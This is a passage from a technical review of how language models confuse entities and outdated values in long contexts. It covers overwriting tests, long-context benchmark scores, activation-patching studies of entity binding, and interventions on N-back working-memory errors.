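| Another value of the same key | 46.0% | 56.1% |
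| A value of a different key | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value that was not in the stream | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| A near miss | 1.8% | 0.7% |

An intrusion is an error in which the model returns a value that was present but belongs to another time or another entity. In nearly all the intrusions here, the models found the right key but returned its value from another time. In a stream with 46 keys, the 45 keys not being asked about held 45 of every 46 values but supplied only about 1 percent of the models' wrong values.

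When each key had few values, wrong answers about the first value tended to come from late in the stream, and wrong answers about the latest value tended to come from early in it. As the number of values per key grew, the average position of both kinds of wrong answer moved to the middle. Choosing at random among all the key's values would produce the same average, but so would an even mix of very early and very late values.

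Crosstalk could produce this pattern too. Two mentions of "visual art" overlap far more than "visual art" and "tools" do, so crosstalk should be strongest between mentions of the same key. But the mix-up between Ann and Pete requires crosstalk between different keys, and these experiments show almost no sign of it.

That result may not carry over to customers and addresses, because each key in these streams had its own kind of value. A model asked for a visual art can reject "hammer" by its meaning, even if its memory returns that word, but it can't rule out Pete's address for Ann in this way. Ravulapalli and Chadha's static lists are a fairer test in this respect, since any task could belong to any entity. An overwriting test with 46 customers whose addresses keep changing would show whether models still return a value from the right key when the values are interchangeable.

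A theory of entity confusion therefore has to treat the link between an address and its owner separately from the link between an address and the time when it was valid. An agent can match every address to the right customer and still send Ann's parcel to a house she left last month. A test that counts every wrong address as confusion between customers would misclassify this error.

The two studies differ on how often models invent values. Wang and Sun describe three stages. At low load, errors are few and the wrong values come from updates just before the latest one. At moderate load, they come from much earlier updates. At high load, models increasingly return values that never appeared in the stream, along with some of the first values that did. In Chattaraj and Raj's data, values from outside the stream make up only 0.2 percent of errors on the latest value, or about 20 cases.

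The disagreement matters because a badly blurred vector could resemble a value that never appeared in the stream, while a choice between intact memories should return only values that did. Chattaraj and Raj combined the errors from all loads, which could hide a rise at the highest loads, though with only about 20 cases in total, that rise would have to be small. The studies also used different models and word lists, and neither provides enough detail to settle the question.

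Users would rarely notice either kind of error. According to Chattaraj and Raj, more than 97 percent of the failed answers gave no sign of uncertainty. The model explicitly refused to answer only questions about the latest value, and these refusals made up 8.6 percent of the cases in which it returned no value for such questions.

### Attempts to make models forget

People can deliberately set aside outdated information when told to. Wang and Sun tried to get the same effect in models by inserting instructions near the end of the stream. They told the model to forget all previous updates to a particular key, to pay close attention to what followed, or that a new session was starting. None of these instructions helped much. At 100 updates per key, the instruction to forget improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and it made GPT-4.1 mini less accurate.

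The instruction to forget also changed which errors the models made. Their wrong answers clustered around the instruction's position, often on the values just before it. The instruction seems to have drawn the models' attention to the values they were supposed to ignore.

Wang and Sun also asked models to work out where the answer would be before giving it. The models correctly replied that it was at the end of the stream, but their accuracy did not improve. Written reasoning helped in only one of the four pairs of models they compared, where it improved a weak model. These comparisons stopped at about 100 updates per key because the reasoning models reached their output limit.

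The remedy that worked was a simulated session reset. Wang and Sun inserted a fake exchange in which the user asks for the current value of every key, the assistant gives made-up answers, and the user starts a new tracking task with the remaining updates. With the reset, Gemini 2.0 Flash was as accurate at 150 updates per key as it was at 30 to 45 without it.

This is a large improvement, but the old values still interfered. Wang and Sun placed the reset 120 updates before the final question. If that number counts single pairs, each of the 46 keys received only two or three more values after the reset. A model that ignored everything before the reset would then have performed as it does with two or three updates per key, not 30 to 45. Accuracy also kept falling as the number of updates grew.

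A full reset would create a different problem by discarding values an agent still needs, such as Pete's address if it has not changed since before the reset. Wang and Sun make the same point, noting that real tasks need selective access to earlier information.

Xie (2026) built a more selective method into the model itself in *Learning to Forget*. For each stored token, the system computes a short vector that represents which item the token is about. If a later token has a very similar vector, the system flags the earlier token as possibly outdated. A small trained network then gives each token a retention score r between 0 and 1, and the model adds 5 · ln r to the token's attention score. For a token with r = 0.01, this lowers the attention score by about 23, which reduces the token's weight by a factor of about ten billion.

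In a transformer with 793,000 parameters, this method recalled the latest value 99.5 percent of the time at an interference depth of 5 and 97.0 percent at a depth of 10. Five alternatives, including ordinary full attention, stayed below 18 percent at every depth. Large models already handle so few updates almost perfectly, so these results are little evidence of how much the method would help them. The method could also create a new source of entity confusion. If the vectors for Anna Berg and Anne Berg are similar enough, an update to Anne's address would mark Anna's as outdated.

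### Near-identical targets in late 2026

GPT-5.2 had trouble with eight identical requests in one long conversation on the multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR) test. This is like giving one key eight values, except that the model can be asked for any of them. A model that finds all eight replies but can't tell their order would choose correctly only one time in eight.

In March 2026, models' scores on the version with eight identical requests still varied widely at very long lengths. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) lists 76 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5 percent for Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens, and 36.6 percent for GPT-5.4 between 512,000 and a million. In July, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reported 54.0 percent for that model at a million tokens, about twice the score of earlier Gemini models. The model averaged 91.8 percent on conversations of up to 128,000 tokens,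 so length still had a large effect even though the number of targets stayed at eight.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September with nearly perfect scores. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 91.5 percent between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 73.8 percent between 512,000 and one million, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Eight identical requests, up to a million tokens |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5% |
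| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Google uses its own version of the test and measures at a single length, whereas OpenAI averages over a range of lengths. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard that includes OpenAI's version, because developers' own results did not cover recent models thoroughly or consistently. Progress within OpenAI's series is easier to interpret. Between March and September, its models went from 63 points below a perfect score at the longest lengths to 4 points below.

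Such rapid progress makes a fixed limit in the transformer design unlikely, at least for eight targets. It doesn't prove that newer models could handle 46 keys with hundreds of values each, because eight competitors are far fewer than 400 and the two overwriting studies included no models newer than 2025.

Longer reasoning may account for some of the gains. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.2 percent at 256,000 tokens, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 91.9 percent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, attributes the older model's score to a very large reasoning budget, which the newer one does not support. A model that can reason at length can list the matching requests in order and count to the one it needs. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so its results don't show how often GPT-6 Astra would pick the wrong reply if it answered without reasoning first.

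## How language models link entities to their attributes

Language models usually keep each entity's details on the tokens that mention it, rather than adding up all the entities in a text in a single vector. To answer a question, they find the right tokens through a kind of internal address. The lookup fails when these addresses become hard to tell apart or when a change meant for one entity affects another. Sometimes the model retrieves the right answer but gives a different one. The number of dimensions in a vector does not predict any of these failures.

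### Swapping activations between two texts

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two texts, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes. Nothing else differs, so any change in the answer must come from the copied activations. Unlike a successful probe, a successful patch therefore shows that the model uses the information those activations carry.

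*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) applied this method to short texts about people and places. Suppose that in one text Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, while in another Carol lives in the capital of Italy and Dave in the capital of Japan. The researchers replace the activations at "France" with those at "Italy" in every layer and change nothing else in the first run. When asked where Alice lives, the model answers Rome, and it still answers Bangkok for Bob.

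The activations at a country's name must therefore contain a link to its owner. Feng and Steinhardt concluded that the model gives each name and its attribute a shared abstract label, which they call a binding ID, and answers questions by matching labels. The link can't be the owner's name, because the model assigned "Italy" to Alice even though it belonged to Carol in its original text. It isn't the exact place in the text either, because the answers barely changed when Feng and Steinhardt edited the model's position information so that the two countries traded places. Later work describes the label as the pair's number in the list, such as "first" or "second".

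The label is a vector that the model adds to the vector for the country. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second labels by averaging over 500 samples. To switch the countries' labels, they added this difference to the activations at the first country and subtracted it from those at the second. In the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, accuracy on questions about the first person fell from 99 percent to 0, because the model gave the other person's city. Switching the labels on the names had the same effect, and switching both sets of labels brought accuracy back to 97 percent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

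This is a superposition of a country and a label, not of several people. The number of people still matters because each person-country pair needs a label that the model can tell apart from the others. When Feng and Steinhardt moved two labels close together, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, no better than chance. They used only two or three pairs at a time, so their experiments don't show how many labels a model can keep apart.

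### Three ways to find the right pair

*Mixing Mechanisms* extended the method to lists of up to 20 groups of entities and found that models retrieve an attribute in three ways, only one of which uses labels for list order. In the original text of its main example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

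The researchers copy the vector at the last token of the second text into the run on the original text, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The model's new answer depends on how the vector refers to Ann's pie:

| Mechanism | What the copied vector refers to | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair in the list | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | Ale |
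| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | Pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | | Tea |

The reflexive mechanism exists because tokens can't attend to later tokens. If the question is "Who loves pie?", the model has to find Ann, but it read "Ann" before "pie", so Ann's token contains nothing about pie. According to *Mixing Mechanisms*, the model instead copies a pointer to Ann forward onto "pie", then retrieves that pointer when it processes the question.

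The pointer is distinct from the answer itself. When the researchers patched in a pointer to an answer absent from the original text, such as "cod", the model did not give that answer. When they applied the same kind of patch one layer later, after retrieval, the model did answer "cod".

The study tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It used ten tasks, such as finding which box holds an object or which instrument a musician played, but tested only two of the models on all ten tasks and the other seven on two.

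In all nine models, the positional mechanism dominated at the start and end of the list and weakened in between. In Gemma-2-2B, it accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers in the middle. The rest followed the lexical or reflexive mechanism, or came from pairs near the position that the patched vector indicated. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) tested the positional mechanism in Gemma-2-2B with a different method and found the same weakness in the middle of the list.

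These patches deliberately make the mechanisms point to different pairs. In ordinary use, the mechanisms all point to the same pair, and when the researchers aligned the positional mechanism with one of the others, the model consistently gave the right answer. The blurred positional signal does more harm when the other mechanisms have nothing to match. When a patch contained pointers to entities missing from the text, the model relied on position alone, and its answers scattered around the correct position. An agent might similarly have to rely on position when given a request such as "send the seventh order again".

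### Entity count and text length

To check whether the three mechanisms account for the model's behaviour, the researchers combined them in a formula. If the positional mechanism points to pair p, the lexical one to pair l and the reflexive one to pair r, the score of pair i is

Yᵢ = w_P · N(i; p, σₚ²) + w_L(l) · [i = l] + w_R(r) · [i = r]

Here N is a bell curve centred on p with standard deviation σₚ, and each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights and σₚ come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. The curve is narrow when p is near either end of the list and wide when p is in the middle.

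The formula reached 95 percent agreement with Gemma-2-2B's answers. This figure measures how closely the formula's probabilities for the listed pairs matched the model's, not the share of individual answers the formula predicted. A version that always chose the pair at the indicated position scored 44 percent, less than the 50 percent for treating all pairs as equally likely. The researchers fitted the formula to only one other model, Qwen2.5-7B, and got similar results.

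Adding groups to a list also makes the text longer, so the researchers padded lists of 3 to 19 groups with neutral sentences to match the length of a list of 20. The padded lists behaved much like unpadded lists with the same number of groups, rather than like the list of 20, so the blur came mainly from the number of entities, not the length of the text.

That conclusion holds only for fairly short texts. Another test on Gemma-2-2B added filler between the groups. The mix of mechanisms stayed stable at first, but at 10,000 tokens the lexical mechanism had weakened, and the position signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Added length can therefore weaken both mechanisms, even if the filler mentions no competing entities.

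### How much space the addresses take up

A language model may use only a few of a vector's dimensions to record which entity and relation an attribute belongs to. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts that link each person to several places, such as a birthplace and a current home. In a middle layer, the activations at the place names form a grid. One direction corresponds to the person's number in the text and another to the relation's number, so "the second person's current home" has its own cell.

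Both numbers could be read from a subspace of just two to five dimensions in Llama-3-8B's 4,096-dimensional vectors. Dai and colleagues then moved a place's activation across the grid while asking the model about that place. The model's score for the place was highest in the place's own cell and fell smoothly with distance from that cell's centre. Disturbing the activations within the grid's dimensions also reduced accuracy sharply, while disturbing them in random directions had little effect.

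This matters for capacity because the formulas for random codes assume that items spread over all the available dimensions. Suppose instead that a model marks the customers' places in a list by evenly spaced points on a line of fixed length, with random noise. If neighbouring points are four standard deviations of the noise apart, the model confuses a customer in the middle with a neighbour about 5 percent of the time. With twice as many customers on the same line, the points are only two standard deviations apart, and the error rate rises to 32 percent. Customers at the ends have only one neighbour, so their error rate is half as high.

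A wider vector would help only if the model used the extra dimensions to move the points further apart. The example is simpler than a real model, in which the noise also seems to grow towards the middle of the list. But it shows how a model could mix up twenty customers even though its vectors have room for many more.

The identity of a named entity can be similarly compact. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) reduced Llama-2-7B's vectors from 4,096 to 20 dimensions and grouped mentions of the same real-world entity almost as well as with the full vectors. But they chose the 20 dimensions to group mentions, and did not test whether the model itself relies on them.

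### Two entities in one vector

Bogdan and Lindsey's *Slot Machines* provides the clearest example of a single vector carrying information about more than one entity. Their prompts described eight characters in four sentences each, and each description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or ambition. The researchers trained a probe on Qwen3-32B's activations at each sentence's full stop to predict the traits of all the characters described so far.

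The probe could learn several ways the model might encode the same trait. It learned one set of directions for the current character and another for the previous one. Bogdan and Lindsey call these sets slots. The correlation between the two sets of probe weights was only 0.11, so reading one slot picks up very little from the other. The probe was much less accurate for characters further back, except for the first one in the text, so the full stops don't seem to represent every character equally clearly.

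The model uses the slot for the previous character when it has to relate two neighbours. Patching Bob's tokens can change its answer to "Who came after Alice?", and changing the slot can make it report a conflict between two characters' traits. For plain facts about one character, the model uses that character's own tokens. When it has to say whether anyone in the list is tall, or name the tall character, patching Alice's tokens changes the answer and patching Bob's has virtually no effect, even though a probe can read Alice's height from Bob's tokens.

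This works as long as each fact has its own token. To test what happens when it doesn't, Bogdan and Lindsey wrote sentences in which two people share one object, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", followed by the same sentence with the roles reversed for drinks. The model then had to complete a sentence about what Alice or Bob prepares or consumes. Because tokens can't attend to later ones, the model can't add "food" to Alice's token after reading "food". The easiest place to store both facts is the token "food" or the full stop after it.

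There were two control conditions. In the separated condition, each fact had its own sentence, such as "Alice prepares food." In the flipped condition, the object came first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", so the model could store one fact on "Alice" and the other on "Bob".

An accuracy of 75 percent doesn't show that a model can store both facts about an object. A model that stores only one fact for each object can answer half of the questions and guess between food and drinks on the rest. Guessing is right 50 percent of the time, so the model's total accuracy is 50 + 25 = 75 percent.

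Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on the main test, and larger open models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, also made frequent mistakes. Accuracy was much higher in the flipped condition, and most models were nearly perfect in the separated condition. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently on the main test, so not all transformers have this weakness.

Limited space probably does not explain the failures, since by the earlier arithmetic a vector of several thousand dimensions can hold two random bindings with almost no risk of error. The weaker models more likely never learned to store two facts this way or to read them separately. They may also have trouble with the grammar, since sentences in which two verbs share a later object are less common than the flipped version.

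Bogdan and Lindsey don't know how the successful models solve the task. Those models may combine each person and verb into a single vector, use separate slots, or spread the facts over neighbouring tokens. All the models had to answer immediately, but a model that can reason first could rewrite the sentence as separate facts.

### When belongings change owners

A model could keep a running summary of who owns what and update it after every change. The capacity results would apply to this summary, because one vector would have to hold every entity.

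Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested whether CodeLlama-13B tracks the location of every object as a text proceeds. Their texts describe objects in seven boxes, then add, remove or move some of them, and finally ask about one box. Linear probes on the last token before the answer could tell whether an object was in that box about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent by chance. Probes for the location of every mentioned object stayed below 30 percent accuracy, compared with about 12 percent by chance. The model therefore seems to gather the relevant facts only after the question appears, although the probes could have missed a nonlinear representation of all the boxes.

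Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found a similar strategy for swaps. In their texts, box R contains a rabbit and box S a sock, and an instruction then swaps the contents. They patched four Gemma and Llama models and found that the models mainly keep the original pairings. When asked about R, the model redirects the lookup to S's original pairing and retrieves the sock from where the text first mentioned it. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to give the right answer 89 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for random sets of the same size.

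Leaving the original facts in place avoids a crowded summary, but the model must then apply each change to the right entity. Tang and colleagues found that when the text removes an object from a box, models often mark the object itself as removed instead of marking its link to that box. This shortcut works if only one box contains such an object, as in the standard test, but otherwise the removal can affect the wrong box.

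Suppose Ann and Pete have both ordered an umbrella and Ann cancels hers. A model that uses this shortcut may leave the umbrella out of Pete's order too. In Tang and colleagues' version with boxes, CodeLlama-13B made this mistake 56 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 27 percent. Erasing the removal mark inside the models corrected about three quarters of these errors. The errors therefore came mostly from a removal mark that was not tied to a particular box, and a wider vector would not add that link.

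### Right information, wrong answer

A model can also have the right pairing available and still give the wrong answer. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 models lists of eight names and tasks, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one name. They trained a probe on the vector at the end of the question and applied it to trials the model had answered wrongly.

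In the 14 models that made enough errors to measure, the probe found the right task in about 32 percent of those error trials on average, compared with 12.5 percent for a random choice among the listed tasks. When the researchers kept the list the same but asked about a different name, the probe's output generally changed to that name's task, so the probe wasn't just recognising words from the list.

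The researchers then tried to correct eight models' answers. They pushed a model's activations towards the probe's answer whenever the model and the probe gave different answers, without using the correct answer. Average accuracy rose by 17 percentage points. Pythia-1.4B improved most, from 32 to 75 percent, while the two models that were already near 90 percent gained 2 points or less. Random pushes of the same size corrected far fewer errors.

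The method had limits. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even pushing the model towards the correct answer fixed only 18 percent of errors, so much of its decision must depend on something else. The probe also recovered little when a later instruction had replaced the original task, so unused information may not explain why models return outdated values. The tests used synthetic lists and models with at most 14 billion parameters.

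These results show that some errors aren't caused by missing information, but crosstalk could still cause them. A trained probe can detect a weak signal for the right task even if stronger signals from other tasks determine the model's answer. To find out whether those other signals cause the error, researchers have to remove them and see whether the answer improves.

### Same width, different errors

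If vector width set the limit, models of equal width and size should confuse similar entities about equally often. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) compares three small models that allow a fairly direct test of this prediction. Each has 665 million parameters and 1,280-dimensional vectors, and the models differ mainly in how attention handles position.

In the standard model, every layer encodes position and can attend to the whole text. In the windowed model, every layer also encodes position, but half of the layers can attend only to the nearest 128 tokens. The hybrid model has the same windows but encodes position only in the windowed layers, so the layers that can attend to the whole text get no direct information about order. Several recent models use similar designs.

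The hybrid model encoded list position less clearly than the standard and windowed models did. From the activations at each answer in a list of 20, a probe identified the answer's position 95 percent of the time in the standard model, 92 percent in the windowed model and 83 percent in the hybrid. The word paired with the answer could be read about 99 percent of the time in all three. Patching showed that the hybrid relied less on position and more on content.

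Enouen and Galhotra then hid four keys in a long text, each made of four words, and asked for the value of one key. The more words the keys shared, the more the models confused them:

| Words shared by the keys | Standard | Windowed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 92.6% | 88.2% |
| One of four | 90.8% | 80.4% | 73.0% |
| Two of four | 84.6% | 75.4% | 57.4% |
| Three of four | 70.8% | 60.2% | 52.6% |

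These figures are for texts of 16,000 tokens. The hybrid did better than the standard model when the task was to return the values for several keys at once, scoring 86 percent against 35 percent. It was weaker at choosing one key and rejecting similar ones, as an agent must do to tell Anna Berg from Anne Berg.

The change in retrieval mechanisms explains only part of this weakness. After further training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the standard model was 83 percent accurate with two shared words, the windowed model 57 percent and the hybrid 47 percent. Most of the drop from the standard model to the hybrid was already present in the windowed model, even though it used nearly the same mix of mechanisms as the standard one.

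The effect of shared words fits the prediction that similar entities are the easiest to confuse. However, the three models differed in how much they confused entities, even though they had the same width and the same number of entities to keep apart. These differences came from how each model learned to address and select entities.

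## Interference or misplaced attention: experiments inside the model

Gong tested whether competing items cause a model's errors by partly erasing the competing letters inside 15 language models during a letter-memory test. This improved performance in 42 of 43 cases, so competing items do contribute to the errors. Sharpening attention barely helped. But much smaller networks avoid these errors after training on the task, so the language models probably have room to store the right letter but lack a good way of selecting it.

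### The N-back task

In the N-back task, a person or model reads letters one at a time and decides whether each matches the target, the letter N positions earlier. If N is 2, the last letter in the stream b, k, t, k is a match because the letter two positions back is also k. In the stream k, b, t, k, the last letter is not a match because the letter two positions back is b. The first k in that stream is a lure, a letter that matches the current one but is in the wrong position. People get worse at the task as N grows, and they wrongly answer "match" most often when there is a lure.

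Plain accuracy is a poor measure here. If 8 of 24 letters are matches, a model that always answers "no match" is right two thirds of the time. Psychologists therefore use the sensitivity d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which combines the hit rate H (the share of matches correctly reported) with the false-alarm rate F (the share of non-matches wrongly reported as matches):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. A model that always gives the same answer has a d′ of 0. With 81 percent hits and 23 percent false alarms, d′ is 0.88 + 0.74, or about 1.6.

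Gong tested models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. Each prompt contained three solved examples and then a new sequence of 24 letters. The correct answer followed every earlier letter, so one mistake could not lead to another. The median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. If half the trials were matches and the threshold were midway, accuracy would fall from 90 percent at N = 1 to 60 percent at N = 6. At N = 2, the models answered "match" to a median of 79 percent of lures next to the target, compared with 4 percent of other non-matches.

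### Earlier explanations

The precision account, which holds that the model fails to locate the target, was first based on results from a very small network. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang (2024) trained transformers with one layer and one attention head on the task. During training, attention gradually concentrated on the letter N positions back. As N grew, the attention weights became more spread out and accuracy fell. But most versions with more layers or heads were more than 95 percent accurate at every N tested, so the account was already hard to apply to slightly larger networks.

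Some of the decline in language models comes from misunderstanding the task. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) had models write out the earlier letter before judging whether it matched. Qwen 1.5 14B named the correct letter only 9 percent of the time at N = 2, because it almost always compared the current letter with the one just before it. Gemma 2 27B started with the right rule but drifted to that easier comparison about halfway through the sequence, and the drift grew stronger as its mistakes accumulated in the text. Llama 3.1 70B named the correct letter 99 percent of the time at N = 2, 93 percent at N = 3 and still 57 percent at N = 10.

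Gong's prompts always show the correct earlier answers, which largely prevents this kind of drift. The models' answers fitted a wrong value of N better than the correct one in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at N = 4 or more.

Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, proposed the interference account instead. They found that a two-layer transformer can learn such tasks perfectly, but a varied set of pretrained language models can't do them reliably. The pretrained models hold several letters in overlapping representations and have to suppress the irrelevant ones to isolate the target, rather than simply copying the relevant letter from the text. The researchers improved performance by suppressing information about the letters' identity.

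Gong points out that this evidence doesn't exclude the precision account, which also predicts errors from neighbouring positions. The averages in the earlier work show that attention usually peaks at the target, but they don't show where it goes when the model makes a mistake.

### Where attention goes when the model is wrong

To find the attention heads that matter most for the task, Gong used activation patching between sequences that differed only in the target letter. At N = 2, copying the output of the single most important head from one run to the other restored 16 to 73 percent of the difference between them, depending on the model.

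He then checked where the five most important heads attended on misses, the true matches that a model reported as "no match". In the median model, the target received less attention than one of its two neighbours on only 16 percent of misses at N = 2, 7 percent at N = 3 and 8 percent at N = 4. In some of these misses, the heads' outputs already pointed to the wrong answer, while in others they pointed to the right answer but later layers did not preserve it.

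This standard for being "on target" is lenient. Heads that put 30 percent of their attention on the target and 25 percent on each neighbour would meet it, although most of what they retrieved would come from other letters.

The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, is also an exception. Its attention was off target on 68 percent of misses at N = 2 and 51 percent at N = 3. The selected heads contribute less in this model, so their attention is weaker evidence of how it reaches its answers. Still, the evidence that attention is on target comes mostly from models with fewer than 7 billion parameters.

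In 91 to 96 percent of false alarms on lures, by contrast, a neighbouring letter, usually the lure itself, received more attention than the target. Gong suggests that the heads search by content for an earlier copy of the current letter, which is at the target position on a match trial and at the lure's position on a lure trial. On this view, attending to the lure is a normal part of the search, and the mistake is treating a copy in the wrong position as a match.

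That explanation fits the attention pattern on correct answers. The heads attended to the target on about 90 percent of correctly reported matches but only about 25 percent of correctly rejected non-matches. A stronger test would compare lures the model rejected with lures it accepted. If the heads attended to the lure equally often in both cases, attention could not explain why the model got some right and others wrong.

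### What the model's activations contain

Rejecting a lure requires information about how far back the matching letter was. Gong trained linear probes on the residual stream at the current letter to distinguish matches from lures. He scored the probes and the models' own answers by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own preference for "match" | 0.63 | 0.58 |
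| Probe at the best layer | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Model's false alarms on lures that the probe identifies as lures | 95% | 86% |

These are medians over the 15 models. The probes performed at chance on the input, where the vector represents only the current letter, so the layers must have added the distance information. This information was clearest in the middle layers and faded towards the output.

The probe learns from labelled examples which distance counts as a match, whereas the model has to infer this from the prompt. If a vector recorded only "the same letter appeared three positions ago", a probe trained for N = 2 could use it to reject that lure perfectly. The model could have the same information and still fail to apply the rule that only a distance of two counts. The probe results therefore show that the problem arises after the search for a matching letter, but they don't show that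 content from other letters corrupts the decision.

### Removing the competing letters

Gong next changed the models' activations and measured the effect on d′, resetting the decision threshold each time. To sharpen attention, he divided the attention scores of the three most important heads by 0.67, which makes every difference between scores 1.5 times as large. For example, if the target scored 1 above a neighbour, its weight would rise from 2.7 to 4.5 times the neighbour's.

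To remove the competing content, he found the directions in the residual stream that distinguish the 20 possible letters. For each decision, he then halved the components along those directions for every earlier letter except the target, at every layer.

| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Flatten the top three heads | −0.32 |
| Replace the top ten heads' outputs with their averages | −0.93 |
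| Do the same to ten random heads | 0.00 |
| Remove half of the competitors' letter content | +0.60 |
| Remove all of the competitors' letter content | +0.46 |
| Remove content along random directions instead | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter content instead | −1.54 |

Most of the figures cover N = 2 to 4, but those for flattening and for removing the target's content cover only N = 2 and 3. An increase of 0.60 from a d′ of 1.4 would raise accuracy from about 76 to 84 percent, assuming balanced trials and a threshold midway between the two distributions. The two controls on the letter content show that the improvement depends on which information Gong removed and from which letters.

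Removing half of the competitors' content produced the largest single gain in the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, at N = 3. Its d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.88 at N = 2, from 1.60 to 3.38 at N = 3 and from 1.29 to 2.05 at N = 4. Across all 15 models, larger ones tended to gain more.

Gong also repeated Xiong and colleagues' intervention, which removes a single direction at the positions where the model answers. The median gain was 0.11, about a fifth as large.

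### Why sharpening does so little

Gong's Proposition 1 is a simple model of the decision that explains these differences. A model's preference for "match" is the sum of a useful signal, content from competing letters and unrelated noise. Let s be the average difference that the signal makes between matches and non-matches, and let b be the difference that competing letters make. Lures push non-matches towards "match", which makes b negative. If the competing content has variance v and the other noise has variance u, then

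d′ = (s + b)/√(v + u)

Removing a fraction α of the competitors' content changes this to

d′ = (s + (1 − α)b)/√((1 − α)²v + u)

Removing the content raises d′ because it weakens the misleading push and reduces the noise. With s = 3, b = −1 and v = u = 1, d′ rises from 1.4 to 2.2 when half of the content is removed and to 3.0 when all of it is removed.

Sharpening can remove only the competing content that the sharpened heads retrieve. If a head already puts 95 percent of its attention weight on the target, sharpening can redirect at most the remaining 5 percent. Other heads and layers keep adding competing content.

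The formula correctly predicts that false alarms fall with little loss of hits. At N = 2 and 3, removing half the content lowered the median false-alarm rate from 23 to 9 percent, while the median hit rate rose from 81 to 83 percent. The formula wrongly predicts that removing everything helps more than removing half. Gong doesn't explain why this prediction fails, but complete removal may produce activations that later layers can't process normally.

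### What the intervention leaves open

The argument about sharpening applies to heads that already attend to the target. On most false alarms, the heads attend to the lure instead. If the lure's score is higher than the target's, sharpening can't correct the error because it gives the lure more weight. The weak effect of sharpening is therefore evidence against blurred attention, but not against attention concentrated on the wrong letter.

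Removing the competitors' letters also changes attention. Heads compare the current letter with keys computed from the earlier tokens' residual streams, and Gong edited those streams at every layer. A lure whose letter is half erased should receive less attention from a head that matches on that letter. The improvement could come from less attention to the lure, less content retrieved from it, or both. Holding the attention weights fixed while removing the letters would separate these effects.

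The intervention also reveals which position counts, something the model should have worked out itself. A model could ignore position and answer "match" whenever the current letter appeared earlier. Blurring every letter except the target makes this crude rule work much better. Gong therefore treats the intervention as a test of cause and effect, not as a practical remedy.

The two main pieces of evidence also come from different errors. In misses, attention was usually on the target, but removing the competitors mostly reduced false alarms, in which attention was usually on the lure. The exact split between misses and false alarms depends partly on the threshold, which Gong reset after each change. Together, these results show that competing letters affect the decision, but not that corrupted content is the only cause of the errors.

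### When a model reports the wrong variable

Entity confusion usually involves a key and a value, rather than the comparison of positions that n-back requires. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied key-value errors in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. A typical prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and then KEY2 to "banana", with filler after each, and then asks for KEY1. In a second task, the same key receives several values and the model has to give the first. Karim and colleagues call a wrong answer a "procedural hallucination" when the prompt unambiguously settles the question.

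The researchers counted answers that gave the wrong value separately from answers that gave none of the roughly 50 possible values. In the main tests, most errors were wrong values. The researchers had repeated the competing value twelve times in the filler text to provoke such errors.

With 256 tokens in each stretch of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered 20 percent of the two-key questions correctly. When it chose a wrong value, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right one 74 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent by chance. With 512 tokens, the model got every question wrong, and the probe recovered the right value 39 percent of the time. On the first-value task, the probe's recovery rate was 35 percent at 256 tokens and 12 percent at 512. The right value was therefore often still available at the shorter distance, but the probe recovered it less often as the distance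 grew.

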